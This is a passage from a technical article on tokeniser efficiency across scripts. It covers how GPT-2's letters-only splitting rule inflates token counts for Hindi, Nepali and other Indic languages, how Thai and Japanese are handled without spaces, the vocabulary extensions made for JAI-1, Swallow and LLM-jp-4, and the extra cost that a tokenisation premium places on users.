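Across the whole range, fertility changed by 1.7% under the letters-only rule and by 33.9% under the corrected one. A tokeniser with 5% Nepali and the corrected rule needed fewer than half as many tokens as one with 95% Nepali and the letters-only rule. Developers can also use this pattern to diagnose the fault without reading any code. If a language's token count barely changes as its share of the training text rises, an earlier step in the process is preventing it from falling.

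They then repeated the comparison in four more languages, chosen in advance to cover a wide range of predicted floors. Half of each training sample was English. The two tokenisers in each pair differed only in whether the rule allowed marks.

| Language | Floor, letters only | Measured, letters only | Measured, letters and marks | Rise in English fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 3.36 | 1.32 | 1.6% |
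| Bengali | 4.65 | 4.73 | 1.50 | 2.2% |
| Nepali | 4.67 | 4.78 | 1.58 | 2.1% |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 6.85 | 1.77 | 2.2% |
| Malayalam | 7.34 | 7.48 | 2.11 | 2.4% |

Under the letters-only rule, every tokeniser's token count was within 2.2% of the minimum possible. The rule had already made nearly every possible cut, so BPE had almost nothing left to merge. The effect was smallest in Hindi of the five languages, but its token count still fell by more than 60%.

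Whole words in the other language take some of the vocabulary entries English would otherwise have, and the resulting penalty for English grows with that language's share of the text. In the Nepali experiment, the penalty rose from 0.25% when 5% of the text was Nepali to 11.0% when 95% was.

A general multilingual tokeniser would not give half its training text to Hindi, so most developers who change the rule can expect more than 1.32 tokens per word. The Nepali experiment shows that the size of the fault does not depend on Hindi's share of the training text.

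### Language models trained with each rule

Fewer tokens do not guarantee a better model, so Regmi and colleagues trained three language models of 268 million parameters on Nepali and English. They trained the first two on 4 billion tokens each, one with the letters-only rule and the other with the corrected rule. Because the corrected rule packs more text into each token, the second model's training covered more text. They trained the third with the letters-only rule on enough tokens to cover the same text as the second, and this took 59% more computation.

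| Splitting rule | Training tokens | Nepali, bits per byte | English, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 4.00 billion | 0.4080 | 1.1706 |
| Letters and marks | 4.00 billion | 0.3899 | 1.1490 |
| Letters only, same text as the row above | 6.36 billion | 0.3925 | 1.1342 |

With equal computation, the corrected rule reduced bits per byte by 4.4% in Nepali and 1.8% in English. The same token budget covered more text in both languages, so English improved even though the corrected tokeniser splits English words slightly more.

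With equal amounts of text, the result is much closer. The model with the corrected rule was ahead by 0.65% in Nepali and behind by 1.3% in English. Regmi and colleagues argue that the difference in computation alone should have put the letters-only model ahead in both languages, so the corrected rule must have helped in Nepali. That is a reasonable inference, but they trained each model only once, and a different random starting point could change the size or direction of a 0.65% gap.

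Some of the Nepali advantage may also come from how much text fit in each model's context. All three models had a context of 2,048 tokens, which holds about 430 Nepali words at 4.78 tokens per word and about 1,300 at 1.58. The experiment did not separate this effect from any benefit of having whole words as units. It also covered only one model size and measured only prediction, so it can't be used to estimate how many more questions a model would answer correctly.

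### How common the rule is

In August 2026, Regmi and colleagues surveyed 3,479 repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The sample combined the 2,000 most downloaded repositories overall with the 2,000 most downloaded for text generation, with some overlap. Of the 1,345 text-generation repositories they could classify, 63.3% used a letters-only rule, and these accounted for 72.5% of downloads over 30 days. When they counted each distinct tokeniser once, so that popular models with many adapted copies did not dominate, the share using the rule was 52.9%.

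Many developers probably use this rule without having chosen it. Hugging Face's software applies GPT-2's pattern to byte-level tokenisers unless a setting explicitly turns it off, so a file that omits the setting still gets the pattern. Some developers are now correcting the fault. Qwen3.5, for example, allows marks as well as letters within a word, whereas its predecessor, Qwen3, allowed only letters.

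The survey counts repositories that have the fault, whether or not it harms their models. A model that handles only English is unaffected. But among the 78 text-generation repositories whose labels include an affected language, the share with the fault was higher, at 67.9%.

The survey also puts two rules of different severity in the same class. Among the most common letters-only patterns, GPT-2's original appeared in 325 repositories, and milder versions that let a mark join the letters after it appeared in 756. The milder versions have a lower minimum number of tokens per word, which explains how Llama 3 can need only 3.76 tokens per Nepali word when the supposed minimum is 4.67. Velayuthan and Sarveswaran found that Llama 3's pattern produces pieces averaging 2.04 characters in Hindi, compared with 1.56 for GPT-2's. If 1.56 characters per piece gives a minimum of 3.30 tokens per word,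 2.04 gives a minimum of about 2.5.

### When the vocabulary is the limit

Even with a corrected rule, a tokeniser must have learned enough Hindi and Nepali words to benefit from it. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o's o200k both admit marks, but DeepSeek-V3 needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word and o200k needs 2.32. DeepSeek-V3 does worse than Llama 3, which has the faulty rule. Regmi and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's figure to a shortage of Devanagari in its tokeniser's training text.

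*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) measured several current tokenisers on FLORES-200 in the main languages of India. The table shows four of these tokenisers alongside the floors that Regmi and colleagues calculated for GPT-2's rule. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's openly available model, has essentially the same tokeniser as GPT-4o. Krutrim-1 and Sarvam-30B come from Indian companies.

| Language | GPT-2 floor | Krutrim-1 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-OSS | Sarvam-30B |
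|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 3.30 | 2.67 | 1.64 | 1.39 |
| Marathi | 4.93 | 4.94 | 3.99 | 2.57 | 2.00 |
| Bengali | 4.65 | 4.62 | 7.99 | 2.33 | 1.68 |
| Punjabi | 3.25 | 3.24 | 8.19 | 2.72 | 1.63 |
| Gujarati | 4.03 | 4.02 | 9.91 | 2.29 | 1.93 |
| Odia | 4.81 | 4.85 | 16.78 | 6.79 | 1.97 |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 6.73 | 12.28 | 3.15 | 2.36 |
| Telugu | 5.65 | 5.68 | 13.23 | 3.05 | 2.32 |
| Kannada | 6.09 | 6.12 | 14.90 | 3.30 | 2.56 |
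| Malayalam | 7.34 | 7.35 | 16.16 | 3.50 | 2.94 |

Krutrim-1 matches the floor to within 0.04 tokens in all ten languages. (It can fall slightly below the floor because Shravan used a larger set of sentences.) The match is so close that Krutrim-1 almost certainly uses GPT-2's rule. If so, the company built a tokeniser for Indian languages but lost most of the benefit by using a pattern meant for English.

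Llama 3.1 uses 2.67 tokens per Hindi word, close to the minimum of about 2.5 that its word-splitting rule allows, so more Hindi vocabulary would hardly help. In Bengali, Tamil and the other scripts, its token count is far above any such minimum because its vocabulary has so few entries for them that it often falls back on single bytes.

Tekken, the tokeniser of Mistral NeMo, is the most extreme case. Its splitting rule correctly allows vowel signs within words, but its vocabulary has no entries for the Odia script. It therefore uses three tokens for every Odia character and an average of 18.18 per word, compared with 1.94 per word in Hindi, for which it has some vocabulary.

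In *MUTANT*, Rana, Menezes and colleagues at Krutrim (2025) later tested the rule directly. They trained one tokeniser with GPT-2's pattern and another with Llama 4's, which keeps marks with their letters. With Llama 4's pattern, Hindi fell from 3.47 tokens per word to 1.36 and Nepali from 4.37 to 1.59, while English barely changed, from 1.32 to 1.33. These results closely match those of Regmi and colleagues, who used different text and a different vocabulary size.

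A few Indian languages needed more tokens per word after the change. Urdu and Sindhi, which are written in Arabic script, rose from about 1.3 tokens per word to about 1.5. Santali, whose alphabet has full letters for vowels, rose from 2.71 to 3.60. The old rule had done these languages little harm, and their words now had to compete for vocabulary entries with whole words from Hindi, Tamil and other Indian languages.

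### Tokenisers for Indian languages

Sarvam-30B has the lowest token counts in the table above mainly because so many of its vocabulary entries contain Indian scripts. Shravan counted 51,474 of them, about a fifth of the total. Tekken has 5,202, or 4%.

A company can also add entries to an existing model's vocabulary, as the makers of Krikri did for Greek. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes Evon v3.3, which the Indian company Gnani.AI built from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. The developers added 32,000 tokens to Nemotron's vocabulary of 131,072 and measured fertility on different sentences from those above.

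| | Hindi | Marathi | Bengali | Gujarati | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.05 | 3.10 | 3.06 | 3.61 | 3.77 | 3.96 | 3.86 | 4.97 |
| After | 1.66 | 1.94 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 2.29 | 2.37 | 2.34 | 2.77 |

The average fell by 39%, from 3.55 to 2.18. Hindi improved least, by 19%, because Nvidia's tokeniser already handled it better than the other seven languages. When Raj and colleagues automatically converted Hindi sentences from Devanagari to Latin letters, the same tokeniser needed more tokens, and fertility rose from 1.65 to 2.73, because the vocabulary has few entries for Hindi words spelled that way.

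If the vocabulary cannot grow, adding tokens for one language means removing tokens for others. Shravan shrank GPT-4o's vocabulary by removing the tokens for nine other scripts, including 1,722 Greek and 1,561 Thai tokens. It then replaced 2,372 entries that hardly ever appeared in a billion-token sample of mostly Indian text. Odia received 663 of the replacements and Devanagari only 173. Odia fertility fell from 6.79 to 4.13, and Hindi stayed at 1.64.

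Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) ran into the same limit in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*. They compared their tokeniser, Havon, with GPT-4o's at an equal vocabulary size. After they tripled the training text for the 44 languages in which Havon was behind, it overtook GPT-4o's in 33 more languages but fell behind in eight where it had been ahead, including Greek. Its advantage in the languages of India also shrank slightly.

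Havon reduces token counts further by letting tokens extend across spaces. It first learns pieces of words in the usual way, with a rule that keeps marks attached. It then resumes training without the ban on merging across spaces, so a frequent phrase can become one token. In a test on identical text with 40,000 entries, this second stage cut token counts by 14.2% in Hindi, 8.8% in English and 3.0% in Marathi. Arimbur and colleagues suggest that the reduction is largest in Hindi because many of its short grammatical words, such as का (*kā*, "of") and है (*hai*, "is"), are written separately, while Marathi attaches many of them to the word before.

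GPT-4o uses 1.57 times as many tokens for the Hindi sentences of FLORES-200 as for the English ones. Havon, with a vocabulary of the same size, uses 1.20 times GPT-4o's English count for the Hindi sentences, and Sarvam-30B, with a larger vocabulary, uses 1.32 times. Most of the remaining excess in Hindi is therefore avoidable. With 524,288 vocabulary entries, Havon's figure falls to 1.03.

Arimbur and colleagues did not train a language model with Havon, so it is unknown whether these savings improve a model's answers. Results from Rana and colleagues suggest little effect once the rule is right. The researchers trained two models of about a billion parameters on the same data, one with Llama 4's tokeniser and one with MUTANT-Indic, which also allows a token to span more than one word. MUTANT-Indic uses 1.23 tokens per Hindi word, compared with 1.83 for Llama 4's tokeniser. The models averaged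 0.394 and 0.388 on tests in Indian languages, and both averaged 0.279 in English. Many of the scores were close to chance, so tests on models of this size could not have revealed a modest difference.

A low token count also reveals little about where a tokeniser cuts words. *MorphTok* (2025) compiled a dictionary of about 54,000 Hindi words divided into morphemes, the smallest parts that carry meaning. Arimbur and colleagues used it to score tokenisers, with 1 meaning perfect agreement about the boundaries. A version of Havon with 262,144 entries scored 0.40, GPT-4o's tokeniser 0.31 and Sarvam-30B's 0.48, although Sarvam-30B uses more tokens than Havon. It is unclear how much agreement with morpheme boundaries matters. *Preserving Morphemes* (2026) improved a program for dividing Nepali words from 0.961 to 0.969 on a similar score and found no change in bits per byte or in performance at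 finding names, but the improvement was too small to settle the question.

### Starting from written syllables

Allowing marks within words keeps each word whole before BPE runs, but byte-level BPE still starts from bytes and may put a vowel sign in a different token from its consonant. Two proposals prevent this by starting from larger units.

The first is grapheme pair encoding, from Velayuthan and Sarveswaran. A grapheme is what a reader recognises as one character, such as a consonant together with its signs. By their division, हिन्दी has three graphemes, हि, न् and दी. The method collects every grapheme in the training text as the starting vocabulary and then merges frequent pairs as BPE does, so no token can separate a sign from its consonant. However, the starting vocabulary is larger than the 256 bytes, and the method needs a fallback for graphemes that did not occur in the training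 text.

They tested grapheme pair encoding on Tamil, with 150,000 training sentences and a vocabulary of 5,000, splitting the text at spaces. It averaged 4.36 characters per token, and ordinary BPE averaged 4.32. When they trained ordinary BPE with GPT-2's splitting rule instead, it averaged at most 1.36. The splitting rule therefore mattered far more than the starting unit. They did not test the method on Hindi or train a language model with it.

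Orthographic syllable pair encoding starts from a slightly larger unit, a written syllable that includes any consonants joined before the vowel. It would divide हिन्दी into हि and न्दी. In *When Multilingual Evaluation Assumptions Fail*, Manodnya and De Nardi (2026) trained small models to label social-media posts in Hindi, Nepali, Urdu, Arabic and English as positive, negative or neutral. With syllable encoding for every language except English, the model scored 0.74 overall on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each label equal weight. It scored 0.68 when each language had its own BPE tokeniser and 0.63 when all five shared one. They report gains of 26.7 points for Nepali, 8 to 10 for Urdu and Arabic, 5 for Hindi and none for English.

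Manodnya and De Nardi's design does not fully support their statement that only the tokeniser varied. Their model has an extra input that marks each token as one of six syllable types, and it trains partly by predicting those types. Both features come from the syllable encoding. A BPE token may hold part of a syllable or several syllables, so the BPE models either had no syllable types or had types that did not fit their tokens. The paper also gives the vocabulary size as 2,000 entries per language in one place and 3,000 in another.

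It is also unclear which BPE model the Nepali figure refers to, because the paper's table of results by language only repeats the overall scores. The reported gains average about 10 points across the five languages, closer to the 11-point lead over the shared tokeniser than to the 6-point lead over the separate ones. Training with the shared tokeniser was unstable and sometimes broke down, so some of the 26.7 points may reflect failed training.

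The contrast between Hindi and Nepali is another reason for doubt. The two languages share a script, and both should suffer when BPE breaks up their syllables, yet Nepali gained five times as much as Hindi. Nepali had the fewest examples, with 2,005 posts for training and 501 for testing, so chance and unstable training could affect it most. The experiment also does not test the letters-only rule, because its BPE tokenisers used SentencePiece, which does not cut words at their vowel signs. Regmi and colleagues tested the effect of tokenisation on Nepali more cleanly with their three models, and found a far smaller difference.

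## Thai and Japanese: writing without spaces between words

Thai and Japanese have no spaces between words, and in both languages each character takes three bytes in UTF-8. The tokeniser behind ChatGPT in 2023 still needed far more tokens for Thai than for Japanese. Missing spaces cause some trouble in both languages, but most of the difference in token counts arises because a Japanese character carries more meaning on average than a Thai one.

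### What a tokeniser loses without spaces

In English, the splitting rule cuts the text at spaces before BPE starts, so each piece is at most one word. Thai writers use a space roughly where English writers use a comma or full stop. Regmi and colleagues found that splitting the FLORES-200 translations with a rule that keeps letters and marks together produces 21.7 pieces per 100 characters of Hindi but only 4.1 per 100 characters of Thai. The average Hindi piece is 4.6 characters long, about a word. The average Thai piece is 24 characters long, a phrase or a clause, and BPE can use only frequency to divide it into tokens.

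BPE merges pairs that often appear together, so it can join the end of one word to the start of the next. The Japanese phrase 日本語で書く ("write in Japanese") has three words: 日本語 (*nihongo*, "Japanese"), で (*de*, "in") and 書く (*kaku*, "write"). Suppose BPE has learned three merges in this order: 日 + 本, 語 + で, and 日本 + 語. The second is plausible because the names of languages end in 語 and で often follows them. On its own, 日本語 becomes a single token through the first and third merges. In the full phrase, the second merge joins 語 to で before the third can apply, so the result is 日本, 語で, 書 and く, with no single token for "Japanese".

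The tokens of a word thus depend on its neighbours. In BPE generally, where a token ends can depend on text far away, as Zhang and Cao (2026) point out in *Delta Tokenizer*, which describes a system for reusing the tokens of earlier turns in a conversation. Splitting rules normally limit this effect to a short piece of text such as a word, but in Thai that piece may be a whole clause.

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tokens cross word boundaries in Chinese, which also has no spaces. In 1,000 Wikipedia entries, between 14% and 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokeniser. A larger Chinese vocabulary didn't lower the rate, which was 24.5% for Llama 3, with 4,301 Chinese tokens, and 24.9% for the Chinese model Hunyuan, with 45,131. The paper names Japanese as a language with the same problem but did not measure it.

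Such a token causes problems when a prompt ends at the word boundary inside it. In Qwen3's vocabulary, 是一个 ("is a") is one token. If a prompt ends with 是 ("is"), the natural continuation is 一个 ("a"). But those two tokens hardly ever appeared side by side in training, because the tokeniser would have produced 是一个 instead, so the model has in effect learned that 一个 does not come next.

To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the start of the answer, up to a boundary of this kind. Accuracy was 60% to 95% lower than when the supplied text ended at a token boundary, and the models gave the correct next token about a thousandth of the probability. Larger models did no better. The problem mainly affects autocomplete and programs that write the beginning of an answer for the model, since in an ordinary chat the model starts its own answer. A method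 that considers every token sequence compatible with the prompt raised accuracy on this task to 100%.

### Finding the words first

An older approach is to find the words with a program called a word segmenter before running the tokeniser. The simplest segmenters look words up in a dictionary and prefer long matches. This goes wrong when a string has more than one reading. The Thai string ตากลม can be ตา กลม (*ta klom*, "round eyes") or ตาก ลม (*tak lom*, "exposed to the wind"), and only the context shows which. In one Thai phrase meaning "villagers are happy with education", *LATTE-WordSeg-Lite* (Chay-intr, Viriyayudhakorn and Theeramunkong, 2026) counts 33 dictionary words, some of which do not belong to the correct segmentation. Learned segmenters instead train on text that people have divided into words, and predict where each word starts.

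Chay-intr and colleagues compared twelve Thai systems on seven test sets, running each on a single processor thread.

| Segmenter | Method | Average word F1 | Characters per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| newmm | Dictionary | 70.9 | 937,000 |
| AttaCut-SC | Learned | 84.0 | 78,000 |
| DeepCut | Learned | 84.5 | 2,600 |
| LATTE-WordSeg-Lite | Learned, with dictionary clues | 85.7 | 60,000 |

Word F1 is a strict measure because a word counts as correct only if both its start and end are right. In one of their examples, a segmenter misses one word boundary in a line of nine words. It outputs eight words, seven of them correct, and scores 2 × 7 / (8 + 9) = 82.4%.

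Part of the apparent error comes from disagreement about what counts as a word. The Thai for "working", *kanthamngan*, is usually one word in one test collection, two in another and three in two more. DeepCut scores 97.5 on the collection its training text came from and at most 85.6 on the others. A developer who runs a segmenter before a tokeniser therefore adopts one collection's definition of a word, along with segmentation mistakes that BPE cannot undo.

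In *How do different tokenizers perform on downstream tasks in scriptio continua languages?* (2023), Fujii, Shibata and colleagues tested whether this is worthwhile in Japanese. They trained BERT models with and without a morphological analyser, the Japanese equivalent of a segmenter. The ranges below cover the four analysers they tried. The "other tasks" rows average results on the six tasks other than finding names.

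| | With an analyser | Without |
|---|---|---|
| BPE, finding names | 83.5–85.1 | 62.9 |
| BPE, other tasks | 87.5–87.7 | 86.7 |
| Unigram, finding names | 83.0–84.1 | 76.9 |
| Unigram, other tasks | 87.6–87.8 | 87.4 |

Fujii and colleagues conclude that Japanese models should use an analyser. Their overall averages support that, but nearly all of the benefit comes from one task, finding names. The labels in that task attach to whole words, and a model that gives each token one label cannot mark a name that ends in the middle of a token. A model that writes text doesn't have this constraint, so the other tasks are probably a better guide to how much an analyser would help it. On those tasks, the analyser adds a point or less.

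One method, WordPiece, failed outright without an analyser. WordPiece, which the original BERT used, treats any unbroken run of text as a word and replaces the whole run with a single "unknown" token if it cannot divide it. In the Japanese training text, 99.8% of the tokens were unknown. *The Vocabulary Tax* (Singkul, 2026), which compares tokenisers, reports that BERT's English tokeniser uses only 0.17 times as many tokens for Thai as for English. The figure is almost certainly this low because unknown tokens replaced most of the Thai text, not because the tokeniser handles Thai efficiently.

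Current large language models learn subwords directly from Thai and Japanese text, without first using a segmenter to split it into words. Kudo and Richardson's translation experiment with SentencePiece had already suggested this could work.

### Thai: two letters and four marks

The Thai word ที่นี่ (*thi ni*, "here") has two syllables, each written as a consonant with a vowel sign and a tone mark stacked above it.

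| Character | Sound | Unicode category | Code point | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ท | th | Letter | U+0E17 | E0 B8 97 |
| ◌ี | long i | Mark | U+0E35 | E0 B8 B5 |
| ◌่ | (tone) | Mark | U+0E48 | E0 B9 88 |
| น | n | Letter | U+0E19 | E0 B8 99 |
| ◌ี | long i | Mark | U+0E35 | E0 B8 B5 |
| ◌่ | (tone) | Mark | U+0E48 | E0 B9 88 |

A Thai word that looks like two letters with marks can be six characters and 18 bytes long in UTF-8. The first two of each character's three bytes are E0 B8 or E0 B9, which identify little more than the script.

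GPT-2's letters-only rule, which splits Hindi words at their vowel signs, splits the Thai word ที่นี่ into four pieces: ท, the two marks above it, น, and the two marks above that. The later pattern in GPT-4 and Llama 3 produces the same four pieces because it can attach only one mark to the letter that follows, and the marks in this word come in pairs.

Of the 26 languages that Regmi and colleagues examined, Thai has the largest rise in pieces under the letters-only rule (9.02-fold), but that figure overstates how much the rule harms Thai.

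| Pieces per 100 characters | Thai | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 37.4 | 64.0 |
| Letters and marks | 4.1 | 21.7 |
| Ratio | 9.02 | 2.95 |

The letters-only rule cuts Thai less finely than Hindi or any of the other 16 abugidas in the test, partly because Unicode classes several Thai vowels, such as า (long *a*), as letters. Thai's ratio is so high because the corrected rule has almost nowhere to cut text without spaces, which makes the denominator very small. If Thai had spaces and its pieces were as long as Hindi's, the ratio would be about 2.

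A tokeniser with GPT-2's rule cannot use fewer than about 37.4 tokens per 100 characters of this text, however much Thai it learns from. The corrected floor of 4.1 means little in practice, because no vocabulary could hold enough 24-character phrases to approach it. Regmi and colleagues did not train a Thai tokeniser, so their experiments don't show how close one would come to either floor.

### Thai token counts in current tokenisers

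Singkul compared Thai and English on 1,000 parallel sentences. In *JAI-1*, Rutherford, Karnjanaekarin and colleagues (2025) counted tokens in a set of Thai instructions and answers. JAI-1 is a Thai model with its own extended tokeniser.

| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | Thai tokens per English token | Tokens per 100 Thai characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAI-1 | 64,000 | – | 29 |
| Gemma 3 | 262,144 | 1.53 | 34 |
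| GPT-4o (o200k) | 199,998 | 1.84 | – |
| Phi-4 | – | – | 41 |
| Llama 3 | 128,256 | 2.04 | 47 |
| Qwen 3 | 151,936 | 2.36 | 55 |
| Phi-3 | 32,064 | 4.01 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 8.29 | – |

The two measures rank the tokenisers in the same order wherever both are available. Phi-3 uses more than one token per character, which is possible only if it splits some characters into bytes. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 cut text at vowel signs and use more tokens for Thai than Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, which do not. Gemma 3 and GPT-4o also have larger vocabularies, which may explain part of the difference.

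A large vocabulary does not guarantee that a model will encode Thai in few tokens. Command R has 256,000 vocabulary entries and still uses 4.31 Thai tokens for each English one. XLM-R has a slightly smaller vocabulary and uses only 1.06. Thai can therefore come very close to English in token count without spaces or a segmenter, if the vocabulary has enough Thai in it.

### How Thai models changed their vocabularies

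Rutherford and colleagues started from Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, whose tokeniser was mainly suited to English. They continued BPE training on Thai text, expanding the vocabulary from 32,064 entries to 64,000, and gave the new tokens averaged starting vectors, the method also used for Krikri. The larger vocabulary cut the token count for the same Thai text by 72%, from 47.6 million to 13.4 million. If the English count stayed the same, Thai went from needing about four times as many tokens as English to roughly 1.1 times as many, although this estimate combines figures from two different texts.

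JAI-1 also outscored Typhoon2-70B, an earlier Thai model built on Llama 3.1, on Thai tests of instruction-following and conversation. This is only weak evidence that the tokeniser helped, because the developers also enlarged the model from 14 billion parameters to 75 billion and trained it on 1.5 trillion tokens, more than 300 billion of them Thai.

*PhayaThaiBERT* (2023) describes the opposite problem. An earlier Thai model, WangchanBERTa, handled English loanwords in Thai text badly because its vocabulary of 25,005 entries included few foreign words. The developers added foreign entries from XLM-R, leaving out any that contained a Thai character so that Thai words would still be split as before. The vocabulary grew to 249,262 entries and the model from 106 million parameters to 278 million. That is about 767 extra parameters per new entry, so practically all of the growth is in the table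 of token vectors.

Copying entries is harder with BPE, because a token can appear only if the tokeniser can first produce the two pieces that merge into it. If ที่นี่ is in the vocabulary but one of its two parts is not, the entry takes up space and is never used. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* found that extending Llama 3's tokeniser for Thai by continuing its training left fewer of these unreachable tokens than copying entries from a separate tokeniser.

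Removing entries causes the same fault. Singkul studied how to shrink a model for users who need only one or two languages, by deleting tokens that never occur in a sample of their text. Frequent words are built from smaller pieces that often never occur as tokens themselves, because a further merge always absorbs them. Deleting these pieces left a median of 828 other entries unreachable, across 22 languages and four groups of tokenisers. Once Singkul restored the pieces, 15,000 lines of Thai were enough to decide which 83.5% of Llama 3's entries to delete. The smaller tokeniser reproduced all but 0.44% of the original tokens in new Thai text. In most of the tokenisers tested, keeping only Thai-script entries lost between 3.5% and 6.6% of the tokens in Thai text, because it contains many names, web addresses and English words in Latin letters.

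### Japanese: more meaning per character

In 日本語で書く, four of the six characters come from Chinese and stand for meanings: 日 ("sun"), 本 ("origin"), 語 ("language") and 書 ("write"). The other two, で and く, are hiragana, which stand for syllables. Changes of script only partly show a reader where words end. The script changes at both word boundaries in this phrase, but it also changes in the middle of the word 書く.

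A translation of the phrase into Thai shows how differently the two scripts use their characters.

| Language | Text | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | write in Japanese | 17 | 17 |
| Japanese | 日本語で書く | 6 | 18 |
| Thai | เขียนเป็นภาษาญี่ปุ่น | 20 | 60 |

A tokeniser whose vocabulary contains every character but nothing longer splits the Japanese into six tokens and the Thai into 20. The English takes three if each word is one token. Japanese text therefore needs fairly few tokens even when the vocabulary contains little Japanese beyond single characters, while Thai text needs far more unless the vocabulary includes many Thai words or syllables.

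This matches the results in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), which tested ChatGPT's tokeniser of that time on FLORES-200. The token count for Japanese was close to the average for Latin-script languages, which is itself higher than the count for English. On Singkul's parallel sentences, the same tokeniser uses 4.03 times as many tokens for Thai as for English.

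Ahia and colleagues also tested whether equal training data would remove such differences. They trained tokenisers on translations of the same text into one language per script. At every vocabulary size from 5,000 to 50,000, some scripts still needed more tokens than others. The writing system therefore matters as well as the amount of text, although XLM-R's result for Thai shows that a large enough vocabulary can make up for most of its effect.

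Dense characters are so numerous that a small vocabulary cannot include them all. Thai has fewer than 90 characters, which fit easily into any vocabulary, but the official Japanese list for general use has 2,136 characters of Chinese origin, and names and specialist texts use many more.

*Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) measured the effect on 1,997 parallel sentences. "Byte tokens" are the single bytes that byte fallback produces.

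| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens per Japanese sentence | Byte tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 32,000 | 67.4 | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 62.3 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | About 152,000 | 38.4 | – |

At three bytes per character, the figures imply that LLaMA encodes between five and six characters of the average sentence as bytes, and Mistral about three.

### Characters cut in the middle

Llama 2, for example, splits the character 猫 ("cat") into three tokens, E7, 8C and AB. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* notes that none of them carries any meaning.

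Byte-level BPE, which GPT-4o and Llama 3 use, can split characters in more ways than byte fallback can. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) contrasts it with byte fallback, where every token is valid text except for the single bytes. Byte-level BPE has no such restriction, so a token may hold two bytes of a three-byte character, or the end of one character and the start of the next.

Many of these fragments are left over from building whole characters. To assemble 語 (E8 AA 9E), BPE may first merge E8 with AA and then add 9E. The token E8 AA stays in the vocabulary, but the tokeniser then uses it only for rarer characters that begin with the same two bytes. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a search for tokens that models have barely learned, found many partial characters among them and traced them to this mechanism. A rare Japanese character can therefore be harder for a model to process, both because it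 is split and because the model has seldom seen the fragments.

The model can get a byte wrong when it writes. If it ends 語 (E8 AA 9E) with AC instead of 9E, the result is 説 ("theory"), and 日本語 becomes 日本説. If the third byte cannot continue a character at all, the sequence is invalid and the reader sees a replacement symbol, usually a question mark in a black diamond. *UTF-8 Plumbing* proves that any vocabulary containing tokens that are not valid text by themselves can produce invalid sequences, and this includes the vocabularies of tokenisers with byte fallback.

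*One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports both kinds of error in a 27-billion-parameter model converted to write one byte at a time. A superscript occasionally came out as a currency symbol, and some output was not valid text. The developers blocked invalid sequences with a filter that rules out impossible bytes at each step. Such a filter can't catch a character that is valid but wrong, so the only remedy for those errors was to make the model's choices less random.

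Errors like these should be much rarer in ordinary models, which write most characters whole. How much rarer depends on the model's vocabulary. In Meister's comparison, Llama 3's tokeniser split characters far more often than Mistral-Nemo's did.

### Japanese-adapted vocabularies

*Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* describes Swallow, a Japanese version of Llama 2. Its developers added 11,176 Japanese entries to the vocabulary, for a total of 43,176. They learned these entries from text processed with a morphological analyser, so the new tokens should follow Japanese word boundaries. The larger vocabulary reduced the number of tokens in their Japanese training text by 56.2%, and the model generated Japanese up to 78% faster.

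Unlike the developers of JAI-1, they could compare the model with versions that lacked the new vocabulary entries. The entries made little difference except to summaries, which got worse. Scores on questions about Japanese facts and common sense rose or fell by about 10%, depending on the size of the model, even though the extended vocabulary let the model read more Japanese text with the same amount of computation. Its developers suggest that new vocabulary may matter more in tasks with long texts, such as summarising. The gain over the original Llama 2, about seven points on average in Japanese, must therefore come almost entirely from the additional training.

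A developer who trains a model from scratch can include Japanese in the vocabulary from the start. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open Japanese models with a vocabulary of 196,608 entries. Earlier models in the series had extended an existing vocabulary one language at a time. For LLM-jp-4, the developers trained a single SentencePiece unigram tokeniser on about 22 gigabytes of text, of which 68% was English and code, 18% Japanese, 9% Chinese and 5% Korean. They chose these shares by comparing how compactly tokenisers trained on several mixtures encoded each language.

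The tokeniser has no Japanese segmenter. It separates digits and does not allow a token to cross a space. When Liu and colleagues let tokens cross spaces, the text became more compact but the models did worse on tests. The space rule keeps English words in separate tokens, but a Japanese token of up to 16 characters can span several words because there are no spaces between them. If tokens that span words do harm in English, they may do some in Japanese too. The experiments by Fujii and colleagues suggest that the harm would be small, because their unigram model lost less than half a point without an analyser, except at finding names.

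## What extra tokens cost the user

A high tokenisation premium raises the price of services that charge by the token. It also reduces how much text fits in the model's context window, the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. It usually makes the user wait longer too, though the delay is harder to predict.

### One document at three premiums

Suppose a manual takes 20,000 tokens in English, and a model costs $2.50 per million input tokens and has a context window of 128,000 tokens. The effective context in another language is the amount of English text with the same content as a full window, which equals the window size divided by the premium. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports premiums of 1.56 and 4.5 for Bengali with different tokenisers, and the table uses both.

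| Premium | 1 (English) | 1.56 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the manual | 20,000 | 31,200 | 90,000 |
| Price of sending it once | 5.0 cents | 7.8 cents | 22.5 cents |
| Effective context, in English tokens | 128,000 | 82,000 | 28,000 |
| Copies that fit in the window | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

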